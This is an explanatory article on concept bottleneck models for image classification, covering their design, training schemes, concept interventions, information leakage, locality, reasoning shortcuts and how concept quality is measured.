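# Improving the quality of learned concepts in concept bottleneck models

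## How a concept bottleneck model works

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that makes each prediction in two steps. Given an input such as a photograph, it first estimates how far each concept in a list of named concepts applies, such as "striped chest" or "bone spur". It then computes its answer from those estimates alone. An ordinary neural network gets from pixels to an answer through many unnamed internal numbers, so it is hard to tell why it mistook one bird for another. With a CBM, a person can read the estimate for each named concept, and can change one to see whether the answer changes.

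*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) named the design and revived an older idea. Systems for recognising faces and identifying animals already used named attributes as an intermediate step in 2009, but networks that skipped this step soon became more accurate. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than a hundred papers on CBMs, over four-fifths of which dealt only with images.

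A CBM's explanations and the user's ability to correct its predictions both depend on the quality of its concepts. If the score for "striped chest" is wrong, or reflects something other than stripes, the explanation is misleading and correcting the score may make the prediction worse.

### One photograph, three concepts

A CBM has two parts. The *concept extractor* g, usually a large neural network, turns the input into one number per concept, called the *concept activation*. The *prediction head* f turns these activations into an answer. It is usually a single linear layer, which multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The list of concepts is called the *concept vocabulary*.

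Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, built a model of this kind to tell Le Conte's sparrow from the Savannah sparrow by six visual concepts. Three concepts and some made-up numbers are enough to follow the mechanism. Suppose the photograph shows a Savannah sparrow whose striped chest lies in shadow. The extractor outputs activations between 0 (absent) and 1 (present), and the head holds one weight per concept for each species:

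| Concept | Activation | Weight for Le Conte's | Weight for Savannah |
|---|---|---|---|
| warm-coloured eyebrow | 0.6 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| warm-coloured chest | 0.3 | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| striped chest | 0.2 | −2.0 | 2.5 |

For Le Conte's, the head computes 0.6 × 2.0 + 0.3 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 2.0 = 1.25. For Savannah, it computes −0.6 × 1.0 − 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 2.5 = −0.40. The model picks the higher score, so it wrongly answers "Le Conte's", with a probability of about 84% under the softmax, the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities. The products show where the error came from. The eyebrow added 1.2 to the score for Le Conte's, while the stripes, which should have counted heavily against it, subtracted only 0.4.

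A user who sees the stripes on the bird can replace the 0.2 with a 1 and leave the other concept values unchanged. The score for Le Conte's falls to 1.2 + 0.45 − 2.0 = −0.35, the score for Savannah rises to −0.6 − 0.3 + 2.5 = 1.60, and the model now predicts Savannah with a probability of about 88%. Replacing a predicted concept with its true value is called an *intervention*. It requires no retraining, and the user doesn't have to be a birdwatcher, because stripes are easier to recognise than species.

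An intervention changes a number inside the model and does not imply that the concept causes the outcome in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of a swollen knee, which may be a good sign of arthritis without causing it. Correcting the "swelling" entry can still improve the diagnosis.

For an input x, the model's answer is f(g(x)), where g(x) is a list of k concept activations. The design assumes that the concepts capture everything in the image that is relevant to the answer, which is often false. For example, two species may differ only in a feature that the concepts leave out, which makes them an *incomplete concept set*. The model then either loses accuracy or, as Knab and colleagues point out, passes the missing information through activations named for other concepts.

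### Three ways to train the two parts

Each training example consists of an input x, its true concept values c and its true answer y. Koh and colleagues turn an ordinary network into a CBM by resizing one of its layers to one neuron per concept and adding a penalty for concept errors. Training therefore minimizes two kinds of loss, or measures of error: $L_{C_j}$ for the j-th concept and $L_Y$ for the answer. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining the losses.

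*Independent* training fits the two parts separately, and the head learns from the true concepts:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c^{(i)}),\, y^{(i)}\big), \qquad \hat g = \arg\min_g \sum_{i,j} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\, c_j^{(i)}\big)$$

*Sequential* training fits the extractor in the same way, freezes it, and then fits the head to the extractor's own predictions:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat g(x^{(i)})),\, y^{(i)}\big)$$

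*Joint* training fits both at once, with a weight λ on the concept errors:

$$\hat f, \hat g = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})),\, y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\, c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big]$$

The formulas are similar, but the head learns different things under each. If an extractor often misses stripes in shadow, an independently trained head will still give "striped chest" full weight, because it was trained only on correct values, and its accuracy will suffer when the extractor is wrong. A sequentially trained head can learn that this activation is unreliable and give more weight to the eyebrow instead. Joint training also adjusts the extractor to reduce the error in the final answer, so the number labelled "striped chest" can drift towards whatever helps to identify the species. A large λ keeps that number close to the true labels, and as λ goes to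 infinity, joint training behaves like sequential training. As λ goes to zero, the neurons are no longer trained to match their named concepts, and the model becomes an ordinary network.

Knab and colleagues found no dominant training method in the literature. Joint training tunes the parts to each other but makes *leakage* more likely, where an activation carries information beyond the concept's true value. Sequential training reduces leakage, but interventions can have odd effects because a user does not know what values the extractor normally produces. Independent training suits interventions best, but both parts need concept labels.

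### The first results, on knees and birds

Koh and colleagues tried all three schemes on two tasks. The first was to grade the severity of knee osteoarthritis from 36,369 x-ray observations, on a four-step scale from 0 to 3. The concepts were 10 features that radiologists had graded, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space in different parts of the knee. The researchers dropped eight other graded features that almost every x-ray lacked, because the extractor could not learn them from so few positive cases and they made the severity predictions worse. The second task was to identify a bird's species from 200 possibilities, using 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape.

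For the knee task, the error is the root mean square error (RMSE), which is roughly how far a typical prediction is from the true value. For the bird task, it is the share of wrong predictions.

| Model | Knee grade, RMSE | Knee concepts, RMSE | Bird species, error | Bird concepts, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 0.240 | 0.034 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 0.243 | 0.034 |
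| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 0.199 | 0.031 |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) | 0.175 | 0.093 (probe) |

On the knee task, the bottleneck did not make predictions worse, and the sequential and joint models did slightly better than the standard network. On the bird task, the standard network misclassified 17.5% of the photographs and the joint model 19.9%, while the two schemes that train the concepts without using the final label misclassified about 24%. Joint training therefore recovered roughly two-thirds of the lost accuracy by adjusting the concepts to help predict the label.

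A standard network has no concept layer, so Koh and colleagues measured its concept errors using *probes*, simple classifiers trained afterwards to recover each concept from the network's internal numbers. The probes did clearly worse, which is an argument for training a model on concepts from the start when the labels exist. Even a concept error of 0.03, however, means three or four wrong entries per bird. Most concepts are also absent from most birds, so a model can get a low error by favouring "absent". The F1 score allows for this by combining the share of "present" predictions that are right with the share of present concepts that the model finds. It was 0.92 for the bottleneck models and 0.77 for the probes.

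The bottleneck also reduced errors when bird species no longer appeared against the backgrounds used in training. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The standard network misclassified 62.7% of the test birds, and the joint model 48.2%. A concept such as black wings occurs in many species and therefore against many backgrounds, so the extractor is less likely to associate it with any one background. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and do not expect every set of concepts to bring the same benefit.

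### One set of labels per species

The birds come from CUB, a dataset that Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) released in *Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB-200-2011)*. It contains 11,788 photographs, each labelled with 312 yes-or-no attributes. The technical report, *CUB 200 2011*, groups these attributes into 28 sets, one of which, belly colour, has 15 options. CUB became the standard test for CBMs, and one step in its preparation affects nearly every result on it.

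The original labels are noisy. Each came from a single online worker who was not a bird expert, and where one worker chose "red" for a belly, another chose "rufous". Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows were labeled "black wings", every crow received that label. They then kept only the 112 attributes that at least 10 species had after the vote.

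The vote removed much of the noise but introduced another error, because it gives every photograph of a species the same labels. Males and females of a species can differ, as can young and old birds, and a photograph may not show the feature at all. Bogani and colleagues mention a bird seen from behind that is still labelled "striped breast". An extractor can only get such a label right by identifying the species from other clues and predicting that species' usual attributes. It can therefore reach high concept accuracy on CUB partly by recognising species. The knee data do not have this problem, since two x-rays with the same grade can have different concept labels.

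### What happened when concepts were corrected

To simulate an expert's help, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with the dataset's true values. On the knee data, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On the bird data, accuracy also rose substantially, but only after several corrections. Each of these corrected a group of related concepts at once. For example, giving the wing colour sets the values of "red wing", "black wing" and every other wing-colour concept.

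Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the bird result is optimistic. Their simulated expert never makes mistakes and takes its answers from species-level labels. Since every bird of a species has the same labels, each corrected group of concepts also directly narrows down the species.

The effect of correcting concepts depended a good deal on the training scheme. The independent model did best with all ten knee concepts corrected, although it had been slightly worse before any correction, because its head had been trained on true concept values. Correcting the concepts slightly increased the error of a joint knee model with λ at only 0.01, because its activations no longer matched the concepts they were named after.

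When Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer head of the knee model with a linear one, corrections helped less, although accuracy before correction was much the same. They could not explain why. A model's accuracy on concepts and answers is therefore not enough to predict how much corrections will help.

### Hard and soft activations

The activations in the sparrow example are *soft*, meaning they can take intermediate values such as 0.6. Soft activations can be probabilities or *logits*, which are unbounded scores that the sigmoid function would map to the range from 0 to 1. *Hard* activations are always either 0 or 1. With a cut-off at 0.5, the sparrow's 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 become 1, 0 and 0. The scores are then 2.0 for Le Conte's and −1.0 for Savannah, so the mistake looks more certain than before, because the cut-off has removed the doubt about the eyebrow. Correcting the stripes still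 produces the right answer, by 1.5 to 0.

Most published CBMs use soft activations, which are easier to train and preserve the extractor's uncertainty. Soft activations also leave more room for leakage. Values of 0.6 and 0.9 both mean "probably present", but the head can treat them differently, so the extractor can learn to encode information unrelated to the concept in the difference.

Soft values also make corrections awkward. In Koh and colleagues' sequential and joint bird models, the head takes logits, and a logit has no natural value for "true". To correct a concept, Koh and colleagues set its logit to the 95th percentile of the training logits if the concept was present and to the 5th if it was absent. A joint model whose head took probabilities responded better to correction, but its error before any correction was 0.224, compared with 0.199 for the joint model that used logits.

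Independent training also creates a mismatch, as *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) explains, because the head learns from exact zeros and ones but then has to work with probabilities. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) compares several options, including a compromise that randomly draws five lists of zeros and ones from the probabilities, runs the head on each, and averages the five outputs.

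### Labels from a vision-language model

The largest practical obstacle to using a CBM is that most tasks, unlike CUB, don't come with concept labels. Many recent CBMs use labels from a *vision-language model* (VLM), which is trained on images and text and can be used to check whether a description fits a picture.

The best known is CLIP, which learned from hundreds of millions of images paired with text, as *TimeSenCLIP* (2025) summarises. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow, and both kinds of arrow live in the same space. The measure of fit is the cosine of the angle between an image's arrow v and a text's arrow t:

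$$\text{sim}(v, t) = \frac{v \cdot t}{\|v\|\,\|t\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training raises this similarity for an image and its own caption and lowers it for the image and other captions. As the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains, this places images with similar descriptions close together.

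A CBM can use CLIP to embed a photograph and a phrase such as "a bird with a striped chest", then take the cosine similarity between the two embeddings as the strength of the concept. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes this as a way to avoid needing concept labels. The cosine similarity is not a probability, and it has no built-in threshold between "absent" and "present". The alternative is to ask a VLM whether the concept is in the picture and record a yes or a no. A CBM that gets its concept labels or scores in either way is a *VLM-labelled CBM*.

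Researchers can test the quality of such labels on datasets where people have already recorded the correct ones. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) did this in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, using CUB and two other datasets common in this research.

To build CelebA, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, collected 20 pictures of each of 10,000 celebrities and had a professional company label every picture for 40 attributes. Debole and colleagues had their models predict gender from the other 39. Some attributes are much more clearly defined than others. Liu and colleagues' system was right about eyeglasses 99% of the time, but about "big lips" only 68% and "oval face" 66%. Some of that gap must come from the concepts themselves, since people also disagree about what counts as an oval face.

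Shapes3D has no such vagueness. Burgess and Kim (2018), in *3D Shapes Dataset*, generated 480,000 computer images of a single object in a room. Six factors vary: the colours of the floor, wall and object, and the object's size, shape and orientation. Every combination occurs exactly once, so the colour of the wall is unrelated to the shape of the object. If a model's "wall" and "shape" activations move together, the model has introduced that correlation. Debole and colleagues describe each image with 42 yes-or-no concepts, and the task is to predict whether the object is a red pill.

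### What a user needs from a concept

Bogani and colleagues tested CBMs on 705 people. In the sparrow study, each participant classified ten photographs, and the model was right about eight of them. People working alone were right 73% of the time. Those who saw only the model's answer reached 79%, a gain too small to be statistically reliable. Those who also saw the concepts reached 82%, and those who could also change them reached 83%. About a third of this last group never changed anything. Excluding them, the group's accuracy was 86%, significantly better than with the answer alone, though people who make corrections may be more attentive.

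A parallel study on fraudulent emails used vaguer concepts, such as "time pressure", and being able to change them helped people no more than seeing the model's answer alone. The sparrow study also had favourable conditions, because Bogani and colleagues had chosen photographs in which every concept was visible and had checked the labels by hand.

A CBM can help in this way only if its concepts are accurate, and people notice some of the errors when they are not. In the sparrow study, participants changed 33% of the wrong concepts and only 5% of the right ones. Those who made changes rated the model's ability a little lower than people who had seen only its answers, perhaps because they had found its mistakes.

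A concept's activation also has to represent the concept it is named after. A "striped chest" activation that tracks the species instead will be accurate on ordinary photographs but will mislead anyone who takes it to describe what is visible. *Entanglement*, where one concept's activation encodes information about others, can mislead in the same way.

Finally, the model's prediction has to respond sensibly when a user corrects a concept. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested this on synthetic data about robots, where the true concepts are known. In one setting, perfectly correcting at most one doubtful concept per robot raised a plain CBM's accuracy from 84.5% to 91.8%. Corrections helped most of the models when the concepts were well chosen, but could make them less accurate when the concept sets were generated automatically.

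## Why learned concepts carry more than they should

A concept activation can fall on the correct side of the cut-off for every image and still carry information unrelated to its concept. This is one reason why correcting a concept can make the model's prediction worse. A user who replaces the activation with the concept's true value also deletes the extra information, which the prediction head may depend on.

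Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines two forms of leakage, both by comparison with the concept's true value. In *task leakage*, the activation Ĉᵢ carries more information about the answer Y than the true concept Cᵢ does. In *inter-concept leakage*, it carries more information about some other concept Cⱼ:

$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y) \qquad\qquad I(\hat C_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)$$

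Here I is the *mutual information*, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The comparison with the true value matters because real concepts overlap. A bird with a yellow belly often has a yellow breast too, so even a perfect "yellow belly" activation carries some information about the breast, and only information beyond that counts as leakage. Entanglement is a broader term that also includes the information due to this overlap.

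### How an accurate activation can encode the answer

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, trained models on a synthetic task with two yes-or-no concepts, where the answer is 1 if at least one concept is present: y = c₁ OR c₂. Suppose that each concept is present half the time, independently of the other. Then y is 1 in three cases out of four, and its total uncertainty, or entropy, is

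$$H(y) = -\tfrac34\log_2\tfrac34 - \tfrac14\log_2\tfrac14 = 0.811 \text{ bits}$$

If c₁ is 1, y must be 1 and no uncertainty remains. If c₁ is 0, y depends on c₂, which is a coin toss, so one full bit remains. The average remaining uncertainty is half a bit, so the true value of c₁ carries 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits about y.

Now compare two possible activations for c₁, with made-up values:

| c₁ | c₂ | y | Clean activation for c₁ | Leaky activation for c₁ |
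|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With a cut-off at 0.5, both activations predict c₁ perfectly. But with a cut-off at 0.25, the leaky activation also predicts y perfectly, so it carries all 0.811 bits of information about y. It also carries half a bit about c₂, while the true c₁ carries none. A head could compute the answer from this one activation and ignore the other. If a user then corrected the 0.4 to its true value of 0, a right answer would become wrong.

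Parisini and colleagues found patterns of this kind in trained models. In their hard model, the extractor's values for c₁ lay mostly near 0 and 1 even before the cut-off. In a jointly trained soft model with a concept weight λ of 1, the values formed extra clusters that depended on c₂ and y, although concept accuracy was practically the same. With λ at 0.01, the values were distributed more like the answer than the concept. Correcting concepts steadily improved the hard model, but helped less the more a model leaked.

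### Why training rewards leakage

A linear head can compute OR from two clean activations, so this task does not require leakage. Joint training can still produce leakage because the task loss acts on every activation that the head uses.

For example, a head might compute the score 8ĉ₁ + 8ĉ₂ − 4 and turn it into a probability with the sigmoid function. Suppose c₁ is absent from an image and c₂ is present, but during training the extractor outputs 0.1 for c₁ and only 0.5 for c₂. The score is 0.8, which gives the right answer a probability of 69% and a task loss (the negative logarithm of that probability) of 0.37. Raising ĉ₂ would reduce both the concept error and the task loss. But because the head adds the two activations, raising ĉ₁ would also reduce the task loss, even though c₁ is absent. At ĉ₁ = 0.4, the probability is 96% and the task loss falls by 0.33 to 0.04.

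The wrong adjustment raises the concept loss for c₁ by 0.41. This increase exceeds the gain when λ = 1, but λ = 0.01 scales it down to 0.004, so the adjustment lowers the total loss. This remains true when ĉ₂ has reached 0.95 and the adjustment is hardly needed, because the gain is still 0.011. The activation stays below 0.5, so concept accuracy does not fall.

The two losses conflict only when c₁ is absent and c₂ is present, which is the only row of the table where the leaky activation differs from the clean one. For the other three combinations of concepts, they push ĉ₁ in the same direction. Parisini and colleagues also note that spreading information across activations helps the model in practice, because it gives the head another way to predict the answer when the extractor gets a concept wrong.

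A larger λ reduces leakage, but only up to a point. In experiments on several datasets, the leakage scores (explained in the next section) fell as λ rose, then levelled off above zero. At values of about 10 and higher, some models no longer learned the task properly, and in others leakage rose again.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, had already shown how much information can pass through one concept. Using the knee x-rays, they jointly trained models with only one of the ten concepts at a time, each meant to be the grade of a single feature of the knee. These models had errors (RMSE) between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts. Heads given the true value of the same concept had errors between 0.59 and 0.80, which suggests that the learned concepts carried information beyond the grades.

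### Soft activations leak even without joint training

Margeloiu and colleagues blamed joint training and suggested that independent training might be the only safe choice. Their sequential models, whose extractors are trained without the answer, came much closer to the heads that used true concept values. But the sequential models still did slightly better than those heads on nine of the ten concepts and equalled them on the tenth, which is hard to explain if the predictions contained only information about the concept.

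Later in 2021, *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues) tested this directly with concepts that could not help with the task. The task was to tell odd from even digits in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The only two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", and the researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images, so both concepts were false for every image. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, but a sequentially trained model reached 69%.

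A classifier's probability depends on how far an input lies from its decision boundary, the surface that separates "present" from "absent". A 9 may look more like a 4 than a 0 does, so the "is a 4" activation can be higher for the 9 even though neither digit is a 4. Mahinpei and colleagues found that this activation had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction of variation among the images, and that this direction alone could predict whether a digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy.

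*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates the effect with four clouds of points on a plane. The concept is absent in the two lower clouds and present in the two upper ones. From bottom to top, the clouds have the answers 0, 1, 0 and 1, so knowing whether the concept is present does not help predict the answer. But an extractor that learns to separate the lower pair from the upper pair outputs soft values that depend on height, and each cloud gets a different range. A simple classifier recovered the answer 86% of the time from these soft values, but only 50% of the time from hard values.

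Mahinpei and colleagues then dispensed with meaning altogether. They cut the space of pixel values at random, called each side of a cut "present" or "absent", and trained models to predict odd or even from these concepts, using only the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7:

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with hard values | Accuracy with soft values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
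| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

The middle column shows that good task accuracy is poor evidence for a meaningful vocabulary. It is not leakage by Espinosa Zarlenga's definition, since the true values of the random concepts carry that information themselves. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) shows formally that if a linear rule can separate the classes in a d-dimensional image embedding, then a number of random concepts proportional to d will very probably preserve that separation.

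Parisini and colleagues point out that CBMs using concept scores from CLIP are sequential CBMs with soft activations, so training the head separately does not prevent their concepts from carrying extra information.

Concepts also leak more when their activations can hold more information. In experiments by Parisini and colleagues, models with unbounded logits leaked more than models with probabilities, and raising λ helped the logit models less. Some newer designs represent each concept as a vector. *Measuring What Matters* compared two of these designs with a plain CBM on concepts that a program had discovered. Both leaked about twice as much information about the answer as the plain CBM, though in only one training run.

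### Missing concepts and heads that are too simple

Leakage becomes the only way to reach a low task loss when the vocabulary lacks something that the answer depends on. Suppose the OR model has no activation for c₂. If its activation for c₁ is clean, it can only guess when c₁ is absent, which limits its accuracy to 75%. The leaky activation in the table would raise its accuracy to 100%.

Mahinpei and colleagues ran a test of this kind with three independent concepts, where the answer was yes if at least two were present. They left the third concept out of the vocabulary. The other two determine the answer only when they agree, which is half the time, so a model that uses only their presence or absence can again reach at most 75% accuracy. A jointly trained CBM exceeded 90% when λ was 0.1 or less. Either of its two activations could also predict the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75.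 (The AUC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) Even with all three concepts in the vocabulary, each concept's activation predicted the other two concepts with an AUC of about 0.65, although the concepts were independent.

In the same experiment, an unnamed activation added to capture the missing information did so only in some runs, and the named activations continued to leak.

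In a medical example from Parisini and colleagues, a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts describes. If the biopsy image contains hints of spread, the extractor can encode them in "tumour grade". A pathologist who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the information about spread that the model uses. When Parisini and colleagues removed concepts from five datasets, leakage increased in 14 of 15 comparisons. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is useful because concept sets are usually incomplete in practice, a claim discussed in a later section.

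A head that cannot express the true rule creates similar pressure. Suppose the answer is 1 when *exactly one* of two concepts is present. No linear head can compute this from binary concept values, because adding a concept would have to raise the score when the other is absent and lower it when the other is present. With soft activations, the extractor can output 0.95 and 0.45 when one concept is present, 0.6 and 0.6 when both are, and 0.1 and 0.1 when neither is. Every concept is still classified correctly at a threshold of 0.5, but the sums are 1.4, 1.2 and 0.2, so a linear head can get the answer by thresholding the sum at 1.3. The head looks simple, but part of the rule is computed in the extractor, where reading the head's weights does not reveal it.

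To test this, Parisini and colleagues made the rules of three synthetic tasks more complicated while keeping a linear head. Leakage increased in seven of nine comparisons. This evidence is a little weaker than it seems, because one of the altered rules amounts to "c₃ and at least one of c₁ and c₂", which a linear head can express (c₁ + c₂ + 2c₃ ≥ 3). Leakage on that task therefore needs another explanation. On the other two tasks, a linear head with the true concepts reached only 81% and 86%.

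### Where the extractor looks

Another way to check a concept is to see which part of the image its activation depends on. Margeloiu and colleagues did this for birds with *saliency maps*, which colour each pixel by its influence on a prediction. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the leg with all three saliency methods they used. Independent training made no difference here. The researchers doubted whether saliency methods suit CBMs, so these maps alone are weak evidence.

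A model respects *locality* if its prediction for a concept depends only on the image region that shows the concept. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) tests this by changing images and measuring the effect on the predictions. Locality differs from leakage, which concerns the information a concept's activation carries rather than the pixels that influence it.

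On CUB, blacking out the body part that a concept describes changed the concept's activation by 0.113 on average, while blacking out an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. With the tail hidden, for instance, the model still predicted the same "tail colour", because it could infer the colour from the head and body. The difference was larger on photographs of everyday objects, where the average change was 0.144 for the relevant part and 0.095 for an unrelated one.

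They also built images of triangles and squares in which each shape was independent of the others, so no shortcut existed. They could still change every model's predictions by at least 0.4, and those of models with seven-layer extractors by more than 0.9, by searching for the most damaging change to pixels outside the relevant region. But such a search finds weaknesses in most neural networks. When the researchers blacked out shapes instead, a seven-layer model did much better. Hiding the relevant shape changed its prediction by 0.5, while hiding another shape changed it by only 0.05.

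Training on a greater variety of concept combinations helped, which suggests that the data is one cause. If "red fruit" and "round fruit" agree in 98% of the training images, an extractor that detects only redness will be right about roundness in 98% of them. Learning to detect roundness itself would then reduce the concept loss only slightly. Raman and colleagues prove more generally that when other concepts predict a concept well, an extractor can get a low error on it without using any evidence of the concept itself.

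In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) argue most directly that the data is the cause. They observed that the earlier saliency studies had relied on CUB, which has a single set of concept labels per species. They instead generated 10,000 images of three playing cards, with one concept per card ("four of clubs") and the type of poker hand as the class to predict. When the cards varied freely, saliency maps placed 70% to 80% of the positive influence for most concepts on the correct card, compared with 30% to 40% for an ordinary network, which is roughly what chance would give with three cards.

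They then made a version that imitates CUB by always using the same three cards for a given type of hand. The two and four of hearts, for example, now only appeared together, so the model had no way to learn which name belonged to which card. Most of its saliency maps were wrong, even though its concept accuracy was 99.99%, slightly higher than when the cards varied freely.

The card experiment suggests that CUB's labels are responsible for much of what Margeloiu and colleagues saw. A second experiment, on chest x-rays, is less clear. When each x-ray had its own labels, the maps differed from concept to concept and often overlapped the areas that radiologists had marked. When all x-rays in a class shared the same labels, the maps all highlighted much the same area. But the models with shared labels also predicted the concepts less accurately (58% to 64%, against 75%), which may account for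 part of the difference.

A concept can leak information even when its map falls on the right part of the image. In the version with fixed hands, "four of clubs" was one of the few concepts whose map fell on the correct card, but its activation could still predict whether the six and nine of diamonds were present.

### Concepts learned from answers alone

All these models had some concept labels. Without any, the learned concepts can be completely wrong even when the answers are right. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that sees two handwritten digits and must predict whether their sum is odd. The intended concepts are the digits, but the model can get every answer right by representing each digit only as "odd" or "even", which gives 3 and 7 the same concept.

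They call such a solution a *joint reasoning shortcut*. The extractor, the head or both differ from the intended version, but together they still give the right answers in training. Shortcuts are very common when the model has to learn the head as well. For digits from 0 to 4, there are exactly 64 shortcuts if the researcher fixes the rule for adding digits in advance, and about 100,000 if the model learns the rule too.

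In one experiment, researchers trained a CBM without concept labels to predict whether the sum of the digits was odd or even. It scored an F1 of 0.90 on the answers and 0.09 on the digits, even after the researchers matched its unnamed concepts to the true ones as favourably as possible. When the task was to give the sum itself, which allows no shortcuts, the same kind of model scored 0.98 on the answers and 0.99 on the digits. Whether a model can learn the right concepts from answers alone therefore depends on how tightly the task constrains those concepts.

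The damage appears when the inputs change. Bortolotti and colleagues left out of training all pairs with an even digit first and an odd digit second, and tested the model on exactly those pairs:

| Extra supervision | Answers on familiar pairs (F1) | Answers on new pairs (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Correct answers for true concepts, to train the head | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Concept labels | 0.97 | 0.40 |
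| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

A score of 0.01 is far worse than guessing. One shortcut that fits the training pairs is to subtract the second digit's parity from the first's, counting odd as 1 and even as 0. This correctly gives 1 for odd-then-even pairs and 0 for matching pairs, but it gives −1 for even-then-odd pairs. Concept labels fix the extractor, but the head can still learn a rule that happens to fit the training pairs. Other common remedies, such as requiring the model to reconstruct the image from its concepts, did not make the concepts match the digits any better.

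## How concept quality is measured

Task accuracy is a poor measure of concept quality because a model can reach high accuracy with meaningless concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues showed this using random concepts, and simple algebra explains why it happens.

### Random concepts can match named ones

Many recent CBMs start from a frozen network that turns each image into an embedding z, a list of d numbers. The extractor is then a single linear layer, so each concept activation is a weighted sum of these numbers. The head is another linear layer. Suppose that z has only two numbers, and that someone picks the weights for two "concepts" arbitrarily:

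$$\hat c_1 = 0.6z_1 + 0.8z_2 \qquad\qquad \hat c_2 = 0.8z_1 - 0.6z_2$$

Suppose also that the best classifier working directly on the embedding uses the score 3z₁ − z₂. The head can undo the mixing and reproduce this score exactly by computing ĉ₁ + 3ĉ₂, so the meaningless concepts do not reduce accuracy.

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a general version of this. They drew the weights of k concepts at random and asked how closely a linear head on those concepts can match a linear classifier w·z + b on the embedding itself. The expected squared error E(k) satisfies

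$$E(k) \le \lambda_{max}\Big(1-\frac{k}{d}\Big)\|w\|^2 \ \text{ for } k<d, \qquad\qquad E(k)=0 \ \text{ for } k\ge d$$

where λ_max is the variance of the embeddings in the direction in which they vary most. The bound falls steadily as k grows. Once there are as many concepts as numbers in the embedding, the match is exact.

Fewer concepts may be enough in practice. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that d-dimensional embeddings tend to vary in far fewer than d directions. If the embeddings lie in a flat subspace of m dimensions, a linear step can reconstruct each one exactly from m random concepts. If they lie on a curved m-dimensional surface, the number of concepts needed grows in proportion to m but only with the logarithm of d, and the head may have to be non-linear to work with that few.

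They tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, using CLIP's image encoder as the frozen network. They drew each concept's weights from a normal distribution and trained only a sparse linear head. As they added random concepts, accuracy approached that of the same network without a bottleneck. They also trained CBMs on real concepts from an annotated image collection, a database of general knowledge and a language model, but these did only slightly better than CBMs with the same number of random concepts. A linear decoder reconstructed the embeddings more accurately as the number of random concepts grew, which supports the explanation. The pattern was the same on CUB and two other datasets.

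### Making accuracy depend on the concepts

One response is to limit how many concepts the head may use. Srivastava and colleagues introduced the *number of effective concepts* (NEC), which counts the concepts that contribute to a decision, and they compare models at the same NEC, such as 5. With an embedding of 512 numbers, five random concepts reduce the error bound by only 1%. A small vocabulary would have a similar effect but might lack important concepts. A sparse head can use a few concepts from a large vocabulary, and the resulting short list of reasons is also easier to read.

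At an NEC of 5, the paper's own model beat earlier methods by 4% to 51% on five benchmarks. Averaged over several NEC values, its lead was 0.5% to 30%. A ranking of CBMs can therefore depend heavily on how many concepts each may use.

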